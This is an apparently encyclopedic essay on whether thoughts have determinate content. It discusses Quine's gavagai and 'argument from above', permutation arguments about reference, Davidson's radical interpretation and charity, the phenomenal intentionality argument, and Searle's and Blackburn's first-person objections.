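# Is the Determinacy of Thought a Fact or an Illusion of Introspection?

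## What it means for a thought to have a determinate content

A thought has a determinate content when there is exactly one right answer to the question of what it is about and what it means. Most people take it for granted that nearly all their thoughts have determinate content. In the twentieth century the American philosophers W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett denied this in different ways, and philosophers of mind have disagreed about it ever since. Some treat determinacy as a fact that every theory of the mind has to accommodate, while others think it may be only an impression that people have of their own minds.

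Suppose Ruth looks out of her window and thinks there is a rabbit in the garden. On the obvious interpretation, her thought is about a rabbit, a whole animal that lives for some years. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear or a hind leg still attached to the rest, and a rabbit stage, the brief slice of the rabbit's life happening now. An eccentric interpreter could hold that Ruth is thinking about an undetached rabbit part or a rabbit stage. Quine used rivals of this sort in *Word and Object* (1960) to raise a puzzle about how to translate a foreign word. Almost everyone's first reaction is that the eccentric interpreter is wrong about Ruth, but it is much harder to say what makes him wrong.

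### Content and indeterminacy

Philosophers call the aboutness of mental states intentionality, and what such a state represents its content; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) uses both words this way. The content of Ruth's thought is what it is about and how it represents that thing, and so also the conditions under which it is true. The three interpretations differ over what the thought is about but barely over when it is true, because whenever a rabbit is in the garden, so are its parts and its present stage. A rabbit halfway under the fence is a minor exception, since some of its parts are in the garden but the whole rabbit is not.

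One could try to avoid the problem by holding that thoughts true in exactly the same possible circumstances have the same content, so that the supposed rivals are one interpretation. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, sets that view aside as widely rejected. It would give all truths of arithmetic the same content.

If the rivals are real, Ruth's thought is indeterminate between them when there is no fact about which is correct. This condition is strange, and it resembles more familiar ones.

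The simplest kind of uncertainty about what someone is thinking is ignorance. Ruth's husband sees her smile at the window and cannot tell whether she is thinking about a rabbit or about lunch. There is a fact about what she is thinking, and she can tell him.

A sentence can be ambiguous even when the thought it expresses is not. Horgan and Tienson (2002) give the example "Visiting relatives can be boring", which may be about relatives who visit or about going to visit relatives. A speaker normally has one meaning in mind and can say which if asked.

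Vagueness causes trouble in borderline cases. Perhaps nothing settles whether some shades between red and orange count as red, though a ripe tomato plainly does. Ruth's case is not borderline, since the rival interpretations arise even for an obvious rabbit in broad daylight.

Underdetermination is the notion closest to indeterminacy, but Quine kept the two apart, as A. W. Moore explains in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. Two accounts can contradict each other and yet fit all the same possible evidence. For example, two theories of space might give it different geometries, with each compensating through its claims about how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. No observation could decide between them. Quine held that in natural science there is still a fact that makes one account true and the other false, so the evidence only underdetermines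 the choice. Where the two accounts concern what the words of a language denote, he held that no such fact exists. By a fact he meant a physical one. Both accounts of what the words denote would be compatible with a complete inventory of the physical states of the world, which contains much more than anybody could observe.

Moore also corrects the common misstatement that, for Quine, there are no facts about what words denote. Quine allowed that "rabbit" would not have denoted rabbits had the world been different in certain ways. His claim was that no fact settles the choice between saying that it denotes rabbits and giving an alternative account that fits equally well. The same holds for thoughts. Even if Quine is right, Ruth is not thinking about a teapot, and most of what people ordinarily say about one another's thoughts still stands.

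In *Difficulties with Indeterminacy*, McGinn also distinguishes between meanings that are themselves formless and words for which it is indeterminate which of several well-formed meanings they express. He argues that Quine's kind of example can support only the thesis about words, because we can ask whether a word means *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part* only if those are two distinct meanings. That seems right, and it rules out the idea that meanings themselves are formless. But it does much less to settle Ruth's case, because her interpreter can grant that rabbits and rabbit parts are distinct and still ask what ties her thought to one rather than the other.

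Global indeterminacy would affect all thoughts or words, however clear and familiar. Local indeterminacy affects only certain concepts or cases, and a person can accept a good deal of it while rejecting global indeterminacy.

### Four claims about determinacy

People who defend the determinacy of thought may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Our thoughts seem to us to have determinate contents.
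2. Our thoughts do have determinate contents.
3. Introspection, meaning whatever process or processes people use to judge their own current mental states, justifies us in believing that they do.
4. Consciousness is what gives our thoughts their determinate contents.

In a passage that Pautz quotes, Terence Horgan and George Graham write that you know what you are thinking, and that there is a determinate fact about it, because "there is something it is like to think a determinate thought". This combines a claim about knowledge, a claim about fact and a claim about what consciousness does. It is easy to slide from one claim to another, and although all three may be true, each needs separate support.

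A critic can accept that thoughts seem determinate but deny that they are. Ruth has the impression that her thought is about a rabbit and nothing else. The critic agrees that she has this impression but denies that any fact about her thought makes it correct.

One can also hold that thoughts are determinate but that introspection is a poor way of finding this out. On tracking theories of content, a mental state represents what it does because of causal, informational or historical links between it and things in the environment. If such links make Ruth's thought about rabbits rather than rabbit parts, its content is determinate, but she cannot inspect those links by attending to her own mind. Georgalis, in *First-Person Intentionality*, lists two facts that any theory of intentionality must confront: people have a kind of access to the contents of their own thoughts that others lack, and yet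 a person may be no better placed than someone else to determine what his own thought is about. For example, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches can still think that the elm by the gate is diseased, and her thought may be about elms because of the gardeners who taught her the word.

Others trust introspection here but deny that consciousness fixes the content of thought. Introspection might be a reliable guide to contents that something else fixes, just as thirst is decent evidence that the body is short of water but doesn't cause the shortage. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, find reason to doubt that the felt side of experience determines any content outside perception. They can still hold that contents are determinate. Pautz takes an intermediate position. He thinks that sensory experience, together with facts about how mental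 states function, is enough to make thought as determinate as it is, and he rejects only the idea that a special experience of thinking is needed.

These claims do not each depend on the one before. If consciousness gives thoughts determinate contents, then thoughts have determinate contents, but people might still be bad at introspecting them. Introspection could also justify a false belief in determinacy, since good evidence sometimes supports false conclusions. So evidence that people misjudge their own minds bears directly on whether introspection justifies the belief, and only indirectly on whether thoughts are determinate, by removing a reason to think they are.

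### Datum or illusion

Woodward rejects theories on which the content of mental representations comes purely from their functional roles, that is, from what they do within the cognitive system. He calls such theories "empirically inadequate" because they fail to predict that our intentional states have determinate content. He is treating determinacy as a datum, much as a physicist treats a measurement. On his view, we know that our thoughts have determinate content well enough, before we have a theory of it, that any theory which denies it is to that extent refuted.

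A strong conviction is not enough to make a claim a datum. A straight stick standing in water looks bent, and an account of light which implied that it would look straight would be in trouble. The appearance is therefore a datum for optics, but it was never a datum that the stick is bent, however many people once believed it. Similarly, the claim that thoughts seem determinate easily qualifies as a datum, and critics of determinacy can accept it. The claim that thoughts are determinate qualifies only if we know it in some way that does not depend on the theory it is supposed to support. Introspection is the obvious candidate, but there could be others, such as an argument that nobody can coherently deny the claim.

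Ruth's confidence about what she is thinking may also support only coarse distinctions. She can be quite sure that she is thinking about a rabbit and not a fox, but until somebody tells her about rabbit stages, she has no view on whether she is thinking about one. Her everyday confidence may therefore be excellent evidence that her thought is determinate between rabbits and foxes, but show very little about rabbits and their stages. Horgan and Tienson would disagree. They describe the supposed indeterminacy between a thought about rabbits and a thought about collections of undetached rabbit parts as plainly false, and false "for phenomenological reasons", because having one thought is not like having the other. If they are right, we can tell Quine's rival interpretations apart by introspection. But their claim about experience is substantial, and the ordinary certainty that one is thinking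 of a rabbit does not establish it.

Anyone who calls determinacy an illusion of introspection has to show that the impression of determinacy is false and explain why we would have it anyway. We can do both for a straight stick that looks bent in water. We can take it out and see that it is straight, and refraction explains why it looked bent. Showing that the impression is false is harder with thoughts, because we can't directly inspect a thought's content without introspection. That part of the case has to rest mostly on arguments about what could fix content at all. The explanation of why we have the impression can draw on psychology.

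A related debate about consciousness gives some idea of how hard it is to explain determinacy as an illusion. Illusionists about consciousness hold that phenomenal character, what it is like for a subject to be in a conscious state, is an introspective illusion. Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, accepts that they must then explain why we are so strongly disposed to judge, wrongly, that we have it, and he offers a theory of how introspection leads us to mistakenly infer this. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, a defence of illusionism, had conceded that its supporters could at best offer "vague sketches" of how the illusion might arise. A person can believe in consciousness and think that determinacy is an illusion, or the reverse, but either way they must explain why we are disposed to make the mistaken judgement.

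The case that determinacy is an illusion has two parts, and one can succeed without the other. If psychologists found a mechanism that would give people the impression of determinate thought whether or not their thoughts were determinate, the impression would be weak evidence, but thoughts might still be determinate. If a philosophical argument seemed to prove the impression false but nobody could explain why everyone has it, many people would suspect a mistake in the argument rather than accept its conclusion, and that would not be unreasonable.

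### The determinacy argument for phenomenal intentionality

Much of the recent interest in determinacy comes from philosophers who use it to argue for something else. Phenomenal intentionality is content that a state has in virtue of its phenomenal character: on this view, having an experience of a certain reddish, cube-like kind is already enough to represent a red cube. The phenomenal intentionality theory says that some content is like this and that all other content derives from it at least in part. George Graham, Horgan and John Tienson have argued for the theory from the determinacy of thought. Stripped down, the argument runs:

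1. The physical facts leave the contents of our thoughts open between rival interpretations.
2. The contents of our thoughts are not open.
3. Only consciousness could close the gap.
4. So consciousness gives our thoughts their determinate contents.

To support the premise about physical facts, defenders imagine a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth and still cannot tell whether its inhabitants think about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts. They also borrow an example from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein (1982). Let "quus" name an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all her past sums fit "quus" as well as "plus". She would answer 125 if asked for the sum of 68 and 57, which counts against "quus". But her dispositions are finite and addition covers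 infinitely many numbers, so, as Pautz points out, one can always define a variant that departs from addition only for numbers too large for her to compute.

Physicalists have not conceded this premise. Philosophers have offered many physical accounts of content, and Pautz complains that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute them individually nor give a reason in principle why all of them must fail. The 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds another possible reply, that physical facts seem unable to fix content only because we understand so poorly how they do it. The same doubt applies to the Martian, since the defenders stipulate that he cannot infer our thoughts from the physical facts.

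The premise that only consciousness could close the gap is less secure in the form the argument needs. Graham, Horgan and Tienson mean cognitive phenomenology, a phenomenal character that thinking has over and above any images, inner speech or feelings. Pautz objects that they largely ignore the possibility that sensory experience could close the gap. How either kind of phenomenology would do so remains sketchy. In *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, White (2020) argues for phenomenal intentionality but calls earlier claims that it resolves the indeterminacy "largely programmatic", and his own worked examples come from perception.

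The argument also commits its defenders to strong claims. If all the physical facts do not fix a thought's content, and that content is nevertheless determinate, then some facts about the mind go beyond the physical ones, which is a form of dualism. The argument also implies that a creature or machine without experience would have no determinate thoughts, whatever it said or did.

Quine could have accepted the premise that the physical facts do not determine which interpretation is correct, which is close to his own view. But he held that there are no further facts, and concluded that nothing determines which interpretation is correct. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality disagree with him about whether the contents of our thoughts are indeterminate. Their main reason for denying it is that those contents do not seem indeterminate when we introspect.

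## Quine and Davidson's arguments that nothing selects one interpretation

Quine's argument in *Word and Object* starts with a linguist who has to translate a language unrelated to any she knows, without an interpreter or a dictionary. She can observe only what happens around the speakers and how they respond to it. Quine called this task radical translation. He used it because it removes the traditions and shared culture that make it feel natural to match Hungarian sentences with English ones. He argued that her evidence would support several incompatible translations equally well, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

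### Translating "gavagai"

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. If the language also has a word for animals, the speaker would have accepted that word too, but she can't learn this just by listening, because he volunteers only one remark at a time. She has to ask him questions, so she must be able to tell yes from no. Quine suggests that she repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him, since the response she usually gets is probably the one for yes.

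She can then ask "Gavagai?" in all sorts of situations and note whether he assents, dissents or does neither. This lets her estimate what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of the sentence: the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent, paired with the class that would prompt him to dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period, together with similar patterns for the other senses. Quine uses stimulations rather than rabbits because a good fake would affect the eyes in the same way. A stimulation counts only if it prompts the answer. If someone is away tracking a giraffe, the speaker may assent all day to a sentence reporting this, whatever is in front of him, so the tree he is looking at does not prompt his assent.

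Stimulus meanings rarely match perfectly. Quine imagines a local fly that is found near rabbits. Speakers who spot the fly above a half-seen animal will assent to "Gavagai?", while the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, would not yet assent to "Rabbit?". She settles for a close match. Quine regards the claim that the sentences nearly match as an ordinary hypothesis, true or false like any other.

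George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, finds a problem even at this early stage. Quine needs assent to be something anyone can observe, so it cannot be inner agreement. He once suggested identifying it with muscle activity, but we don't normally observe muscle fibres when we see that someone agrees with us. George thinks Quine has no solution. The problem suggests that a translator needs some mental notion from the outset, though it doesn't show that meanings are determinate. Davidson later allowed himself such a notion.

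So far "Gavagai" has been a one-word sentence. The linguist faces a further problem when she asks what the noun "gavagai" refers to. Since a rabbit never appears without its parts and its current stage, the sentences "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" all have the same stimulus meaning. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, or how many gavagais there are, doesn't settle the reference either, because she must first translate "same", the numerals and the plural, and she can do so in more than one way.

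Suppose she considers two manuals, that is, two systematic schemes for turning the speaker's sentences into English.

| What she asks, in the speaker's language | His answer | Whole-rabbit manual | Rabbit-stage manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at one rabbit in the morning and again at noon: "Same gavagai?" | Yes | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Is this a stage of the same animal as that? |
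| Pointing at two rabbits side by side: "Same gavagai?" | No | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Is this a stage of the same animal as that? |
| Facing the two rabbits: "Two gavagais?" | Yes | Are there two rabbits here? | Are there stages of two animals here? |

All of his answers are correct under both manuals. If the linguist had changed only the translation of the noun, his "yes" to the morning question would have been false, because the rabbit's morning stage and its noon stage are different stages. She avoids this by also changing the translation of "same." Quine believed that a translator could continue making such adjustments through the whole language.

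Quine did not prove this. He admitted that he could not produce two complete rival manuals for a real language, because the second would take as much work as the first. Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, argued in the 1970s that the adjustments become harder once nouns combine with adjectives. If "gavagai" refers to undetached rabbit parts, then the white foot of a brown rabbit is a white gavagai, but a speaker looking at the rabbit will dissent if asked whether there is a white gavagai in view. The translator could reply that the word for "white" here means "part of a white animal", but she then has to explain how the same word works when the speaker applies it to a stone or to the foot itself. Perhaps she can always find a way, but that needs to be shown.

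Quine gave a simpler example from Japanese. To count five oxen, a Japanese speaker uses a numeral, a word for counting animals, and a noun for the cattle. We can take the middle word as part of the numeral, so that the noun refers to individual oxen. Or we can take the noun as a word for a kind of stuff, like "cattle", and the middle word as "head of", so that the phrase means "five head of cattle". Either way, the whole phrase means the same thing. The example is convincing, but it shows only that what one word refers to can be left open while the translation of the sentence stays fixed.

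### The argument from above

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) complained that readers had mistaken the gavagai example for the basis of his doctrine. He had meant it to help them imagine the indeterminacy, and it concerned only what nouns refer to. He now distinguished arguing "from below", based on the reference of words, from arguing "from above", based on the relation between scientific theories and observation. The argument from above concerns whole sentences.

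The argument begins with two rival physical theories, A and B, which no possible observation could decide between, like the two theories of space. Suppose the linguist meets a physicist who speaks an unknown language. She can translate his observation sentences by matching stimulus meanings. For his theoretical sentences, she has to guess which of his words and constructions correspond to which of hers, and her main check is whether his observation sentences still come out right. Since A and B agree about all observations, this check may allow her to translate him as believing either theory.

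New experiments would not help, because the two theories predict the same results. Questioning the physicist about his theory would not help either, because he would answer in his own language and the translator could translate his answers in line with either manual. Quine grants that one translation may be much simpler, which would give her a reason to prefer it. He also grants that both may be so clumsy that she attributes some other theory to the physicist, or none. But the two might also be about equally good, and then she would choose whichever she found first.

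How far this indeterminacy extends depends on how much observation leaves open in our own theory. A reader who thinks it leaves open only the most speculative physics has to accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. Quine thought it also left open ordinary claims about ordinary bodies, so he drew a wider conclusion. Many readers will accept far less indeterminacy than he did. The argument is weakest for everyday thoughts, such as Ruth's thought that there is a rabbit in the garden, which are much less theoretical than claims about neutrinos.

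Dolan (1967) objected that Quine's argument in *Word and Object* showed only that part of the evidence leaves translation open, which does not settle whether all the evidence would. Quine's 1970 argument partly avoids this objection because it starts from theories that fit all possible observations. But it still assumes that the translator can rely only on matching observation sentences and keeping her manual simple.

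### Why Quine denies that there is a hidden fact

All of this could be true and the physicist might still believe A and not B, with his translator unable to find out. Quine's step from lack of evidence to lack of fact depends on his physicalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains with the example of temperature. The average speed of a gas's molecules fixes its temperature, so there are facts about temperature. Quine held that the physical facts do not fix which translation is correct in this way.

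The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that this treats linguistics unfairly, because evidence underdetermines translation in the same way that it underdetermines theories in every interesting science. Physicists do not conclude that there is no fact about electrons just because their observations would fit some rival theory, and Chomsky saw no reason to conclude this about meanings.

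Quine replied that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to the underdetermination of physics. Suppose we accept theory A over its rival B, and A is true, including everything it implies about particles that nobody will ever observe. According to Quine, we can still choose whether to translate the foreign physicist as believing A or B. If the whole truth about nature leaves that choice open, nothing remains that could make one translation right.

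Quine's reply does not show that translation is indeterminate, because Chomsky can deny that the whole truth about nature leaves the choice of translation open. That truth includes facts about the physicist's brain. If the physicist has an inner state that plays the role of believing A, a complete account of nature would include that state, even if it would never affect his behavior.

Quine thought that facts about the brain would not settle which translation is correct. "The problem is not one of hidden facts", he wrote, of the sort that physiology might uncover. In *Word and Object* he imagines a bilingual who insists that she knows which sentences of her two languages correspond. He allows that her way of pairing them has some basis in her nerves. But another bilingual could have a neural basis for an incompatible pairing and still speak each language in just the same way. Only their translations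 would differ. Chomsky and Quine disagree about whether such a neural difference could amount to a difference in meaning.

Quine rules this out because of what he thinks meaning is. He opens *Word and Object* by saying that since we learn language from publicly observable cues, we can compare meanings only through people's dispositions to respond to observable stimulation. Pagin (1995) describes this as arguing from a premise about knowledge to a conclusion about what exists. Such an argument needs something to connect the two, because there might be facts that nobody could come to know. George thinks Quine connects them by holding that a claim about what someone else's word refers to is only a claim about how to pair it with a word of ours so as to fit that person's behaviour. On this reading, there is no hidden relation between the word and rabbits for the claim to describe, so if two pairings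 fit equally well, it makes no sense to ask which is really correct.

That would turn missing evidence into a missing fact. But George says that Quine assumes this view of reference more than he defends it, and his critics have had little reason to grant it. Yoes asks why we should not treat "meaning" as a theoretical term like those of other sciences, especially since Quine did much to show that theoretical terms do not reduce to observations one by one. *The bifurcation of scientific theories and indeterminacy of translation* (1975) claims that the indeterminacy thesis is inconsistent with Quine's own realism. Quine could reply that we have reason to believe in electrons because they explain things, whereas meanings, beyond what behaviour fixes, explain nothing. This reply assumes that future psychology will not need such meanings to explain anything, which one could reasonably doubt. Some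 philosophers have proposed that words refer to whichever candidates are more natural, or to whatever they have the biological function of picking out. If either proposal worked, it would give physicalists a fact about reference where Quine found none.

### Translation at home

These arguments also apply to our own language. Quine said that radical translation begins at home, and we can see why by translating English into the foreign language with one manual and back with another. The whole-rabbit manual translates "rabbit" as "gavagai", and the rabbit-stage manual translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage". In the same way, "is the same as" becomes "is a stage of the same animal as". So if Ruth's husband says, "That rabbit is the same as the one we saw at noon", the result is "That rabbit stage is a stage of the same animal as the one we saw at noon." If both manuals fit everything that speakers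 are disposed to say, then so does this perverse translation of English into English.

Ruth would never use the perverse translation. She takes her husband's "rabbit" to mean what she means by "rabbit", which is easy and works. Quine agrees that this is the sensible policy and denies only that it is more correct than the perverse translation. If he is right, there is no more a fact about what words refer to between two people who have spoken the same language to each other for forty years than there is about what "gavagai" refers to for the linguist.

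George argues that Quine was consistent in insisting that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits while holding that the same word has no determinate reference when a neighbour uses it. When Quine says that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, he is using his language, not choosing between translation manuals. Any English speaker will assent to the sentence, much as they will assent to the sentence "'London' refers to London". To raise a real question about what his word refers to, Quine would have to translate it into another language, and he would then take the words of that language at face value. There is no position outside all languages from which he could find his own words indeterminate.

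This removes the inconsistency but leaves the claim that "rabbit" refers to rabbits with very little content. A speaker would assent to it whichever manual her neighbours used to translate her. John Searle and Simon Blackburn object that we know more than this about what we mean. If Quine is right, though, Ruth can be perfectly certain that she means rabbits by "rabbit", but the sentence she is certain of does not rule out the rabbit-stage manual.

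### Exchanging what the words refer to

The gavagai example depends on devising alternative translations, and it is hard to know whether someone could always devise them. Philosophers have since relied more on a simple mathematical argument. Williams (2005) writes in *The Inscrutability of Reference* that if the argument succeeds, there may be no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney.

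Take a tiny language with three names, "Clover", "Rex" and "Tibby", and one predicate, "is asleep". On the ordinary interpretation the names refer to a rabbit called Clover, a dog called Rex and a cat called Tibby. Only Clover is asleep. Now define a mapping *p* that exchanges the animals:

- *p*(Clover) = Rex
- *p*(Rex) = Tibby
- *p*(Tibby) = Clover

Under the permuted interpretation, a name that ordinarily refers to an animal *x* refers to *p*(*x*), and a predicate that ordinarily applies to *x* applies to *p*(*x*). So "Clover" refers to Rex, "Rex" refers to Tibby and "Tibby" refers to Clover. "Is asleep", which ordinarily applies only to Clover, applies only to Rex.

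| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clover is asleep" | Does the predicate apply to Clover? Yes | Does the predicate apply to Rex? Yes | True |
| "Rex is asleep" | Does the predicate apply to Rex? No | Does the predicate apply to Tibby? No | False |
| "Tibby is asleep" | Does the predicate apply to Tibby? No | Does the predicate apply to Clover? No | False |

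Every name and the predicate have changed their reference, but no sentence has changed its truth value. This must happen because *p* never sends two animals to the same one, so the predicate now applies to *p*(*x*) exactly when it applied to *x* before. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because those depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Something is asleep" also stays true because the predicate still applies to something.

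As it stands, the example preserves truth values but not truth conditions. If "is asleep" simply applied to Rex whatever happened, "Clover is asleep" would remain true after Clover woke up. To avoid this, we apply the mapping in every possible situation, so that "is asleep" applies to an animal whenever the animal that *p* sends to it is asleep. It then applies to Rex just when Clover is asleep, so "Clover is asleep", which is about Rex on the permuted interpretation, is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Williams treats permutations that preserve truth conditions separately from those that preserve only truth values. The first kind makes a much stronger case for indeterminacy, because someone who watched the speaker compare his sentences with the animals, in any circumstances, would find both interpretations equally good.

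An obvious objection is that Clover, not Rex, causes people to say "Clover". Defenders of the argument have answered that we could reinterpret the word "causes" in the same way, so that the sentence "Clover causes people to say 'Clover'" remains true on the permuted interpretation. But the objector thinks that a causal link makes the name refer to the rabbit, and such a link would do so whatever anyone meant by "causes". Defenders therefore need a separate argument that causal links do not fix reference, because the mathematics shows only that truth conditions do not.

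Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't change the truth conditions of whole sentences. An interpreter who accepts it can still say exactly when Ruth's sentence about the rabbit in the garden would be true. Only the argument from above threatens those truth conditions. Quine wondered whether indeterminacy of reference might sometimes make whole sentences indeterminate too, and he mentioned an example from Gilbert Harman. Mathematicians can build numbers out of sets in different ways. John von Neumann's method defines each number as the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. Ernst Zermelo's method gives each number after zero only the previous number as a member, so 3 is not a member of 5. The sentence "3 is a member of 5" is therefore true on one translation of number words and false on another. But, as Harman recognised, nobody has any use for the sentence outside set theory.

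The permutation argument's importance for thought also depends on how finely we individuate content. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, points out that meaning might be determinate as truth conditions but indeterminate as structured propositions, or the reverse. A structured proposition is built out of the things and properties it concerns, so a proposition about Clover differs from one about Rex even if they are true in the same circumstances. Williams lists structured propositions among the settings in which the permutation argument fails without a further premise. Someone who thinks that Ruth's thoughts have structured contents can accept the mathematics and still ask why two plainly different contents should be equally good interpretations of her.

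### Davidson on belief and meaning

Davidson took over Quine's set-up in the 1970s and renamed it radical interpretation. His interpreter constructs a theory that implies, for every sentence the speaker could utter, the conditions under which it is true, which is more than pairing sentences with sentences. Her evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude towards it, so Davidson did not try to begin from bare behaviour. But an interpreter can often tell that someone holds a sentence true before knowing what it means.

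People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Suppose a hare runs across the lane and one of Ruth's neighbours says, "There goes a rabbit." He may mean rabbits by "rabbit" and have mistaken the hare for one, or he may use the word for both rabbits and hares and have made no mistake. We could work out what he believed if we knew what he meant, or the reverse, but we start out knowing neither.

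Davidson's solution was to interpret people charitably, which means that, other things being equal, most of their beliefs should come out true and reasonable by our own lights. Here this favours the reading on which the speaker uses "rabbit" for hares as well. But suppose he also says that all rabbits live in burrows, which hares do not. Then he is wrong about burrows if his word covers hares, and wrong about the animal in the lane if it doesn't. The principle of charity doesn't determine which mistake to attribute to him. In real life a few more questions would usually settle it, but Davidson claims that some choices of this kind could remain after every question, with each change in what we take a person to mean balanced by a change in what we take him to believe.

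Davidson did not find this indeterminacy alarming, and he explained why by comparing interpretation with measurement. A Celsius thermometer may give the temperature of a room as 20 while a Fahrenheit thermometer gives it as 68. The two readings do not conflict, and nobody concludes from the different numbers that the room has no temperature. Davidson thought that two interpretations of a person could likewise record the same facts, using different sentences as the thermometers use different numbers. He therefore accepted indeterminacy without denying that people have beliefs.

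This attitude is milder than Quine's. Bostrom notes that Quine wanted to keep "meaning" and "belief", in their traditional sense, out of serious scientific theory. Dennett, who agrees with Quine about indeterminacy, also has no wish to stop talking about beliefs. The comparison with temperature scales explains why rival manuals can both be acceptable and yet clash. Bostrom observes that each of Quine's manuals works on its own, but we cannot switch between them from one sentence to the next, just as we cannot sensibly add 20 degrees Celsius to 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

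### What do rival interpretations have in common?

How well the comparison with temperature works depends on which facts the rival interpretations share. We can say which facts the temperature scales share. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, changes the numbers but preserves the order of temperatures and the ratios between differences. For example, the step from 0 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit these steps are 36 and 18 degrees. But whether a temperature is above zero depends on the scale, since −5 degrees Celsius is 23 degrees Fahrenheit.

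The comparison with temperature scales works well if interpretations differ only by a permutation. The mapping *p* corresponds to the conversion formula, and both interpretations agree on the truth conditions of every sentence, on which sentences follow from which, and on which ones the speaker holds true. These seem enough for him to have beliefs. But then what a belief is about has the same status as the numeral on the thermometer, and Ruth's thinking about Clover would be no deeper a fact about her than a temperature of 20 is about a room. That may be true, but the comparison gives us no reason to believe it, because it only shows what follows if we class aboutness with the numerals.

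The history of temperature should make us cautious about doing so. For a long time the choice of zero seemed to be a matter of convention. Then physicists found that there is a lowest possible temperature, about −273 degrees Celsius. A scale starting there is arguably better than the others, because on it we can sensibly say that one thing is twice as hot as another. Better psychology might similarly show that facts settle what seems conventional about reference, and Davidson's comparison doesn't rule this out.

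When belief and meaning trade off against each other, interpretations share less. They still match on which sentences Ruth's neighbour holds true in which circumstances, and they may explain his actions equally well, but they differ on whether he was mistaken about the hare. On Davidson's comparison, the answer would have to depend on the choice of interpretation, just as whether the temperature is above zero depends on the choice of scale. Most of us would find this much harder to accept about a person's mistakes than about temperature, particularly if the mistakes were our own.

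If the argument from above succeeds in every case, the shared facts shrink further, to something like a person's assent to observation sentences and his dispositions to accept others. A critic could then say that only the behaviour is constant, not the belief. Davidson can answer that his shared facts include holding a sentence true, which is already a mental attitude. But if the sentence's truth conditions are not fixed, someone who holds it true has a belief only in a rather thin sense, and it is not clear that we would recognise it as what we set out to explain.

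Sentences also differ from numbers as a means of measurement. Two people with different thermometers agree about what the numbers 20 and 68 are, but Ruth, Davidson's interpreter, measures her neighbour's beliefs with her own sentences, which are as open to rival interpretations as his. Davidson can borrow Quine's answer that she takes her own sentences at face value because she has to start somewhere. This lets her use them as a measure, but it does not make them as determinate as numbers. Anyone who thinks Ruth's own thoughts must be definite before she can interpret anybody else's will want to know where that determinacy comes from.

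## The objection that I know what I mean

Ruth can give the obvious answer that "rabbit" is her word and she knows what she means by it, even if she cannot prove to a linguist that she means rabbits. In 1987 the American philosopher John Searle developed this answer into an argument that Quine's whole approach to meaning is mistaken.

### Searle's argument

In the 2010 reprint of *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, Searle begins with Quine's decision to count only stimulations and verbal responses as evidence. Searle takes this to mean that we are not supposed to think of anything mental, such as consciousness or an inner meaning, as connecting the two. *Objections to Quine* (2017), a handout for a philosophy course, gives a more cautious reading, on which a behaviourist of this kind can admit that people have mental states but thinks they don't matter to a theory of meaning,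 because any other mechanism linking the same stimuli to the same responses would do just as well.

Searle agrees that indeterminacy follows if we accept Quine's limits. He concludes that we should not accept them. His argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving something plainly false from it:

1. Suppose that what Ruth means depends only on her dispositions to respond to stimulation.
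2. Those dispositions fit the interpretation on which she means rabbit and the one on which she means rabbit stage equally well.
3. So there is no difference for her between meaning rabbit and meaning rabbit stage.
4. But there is a difference, and she knows this from her own case.
5. So what she means does not depend only on her dispositions.

Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority* quotes Searle as saying that on Quine's view "there isn't any difference for me between meaning rabbit or rabbit stage". Searle adds that there would then also be no difference between referring to a rabbit and referring to a rabbit stage.

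Searle also argues that we could not understand Quine's thesis if it were true. Quine asks his readers to notice that "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" are different translations of "gavagai", and then tells them that no fact favours either translation. If Quine were right, Searle says, they could not have noticed any real difference between the two English expressions.

In response to worries about our own language, Quine said that in practice we stop asking for further translations by "acquiescing in our mother tongue and taking its words at face value". Searle thinks a behaviourist has no right to stop there, because if dispositions are all there is to meaning, English is as indeterminate as any other language. In a passage quoted in Gregory's *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Searle calls the face value of our words "counterfeit" if it suggests differences that do not exist.

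The British philosopher Simon Blackburn made much the same protest in 1984. He writes that he knows what he means when he says that rabbits are good to eat. A physicalist looking at him from outside may find his words indeterminate, but for him and his fellow speakers "there is no shadow of indeterminacy to be seen". Hossein Khani points out that this view cannot limit indeterminacy to the translation of foreigners, because the man who says "Gavagai" is also a speaker of his own language. If Blackburn's words have determinate meanings for Blackburn, then the man's words have determinate meanings for him, and the linguist has failed to discover them. Translation would then be underdetermined rather than indeterminate, as Chomsky claimed.

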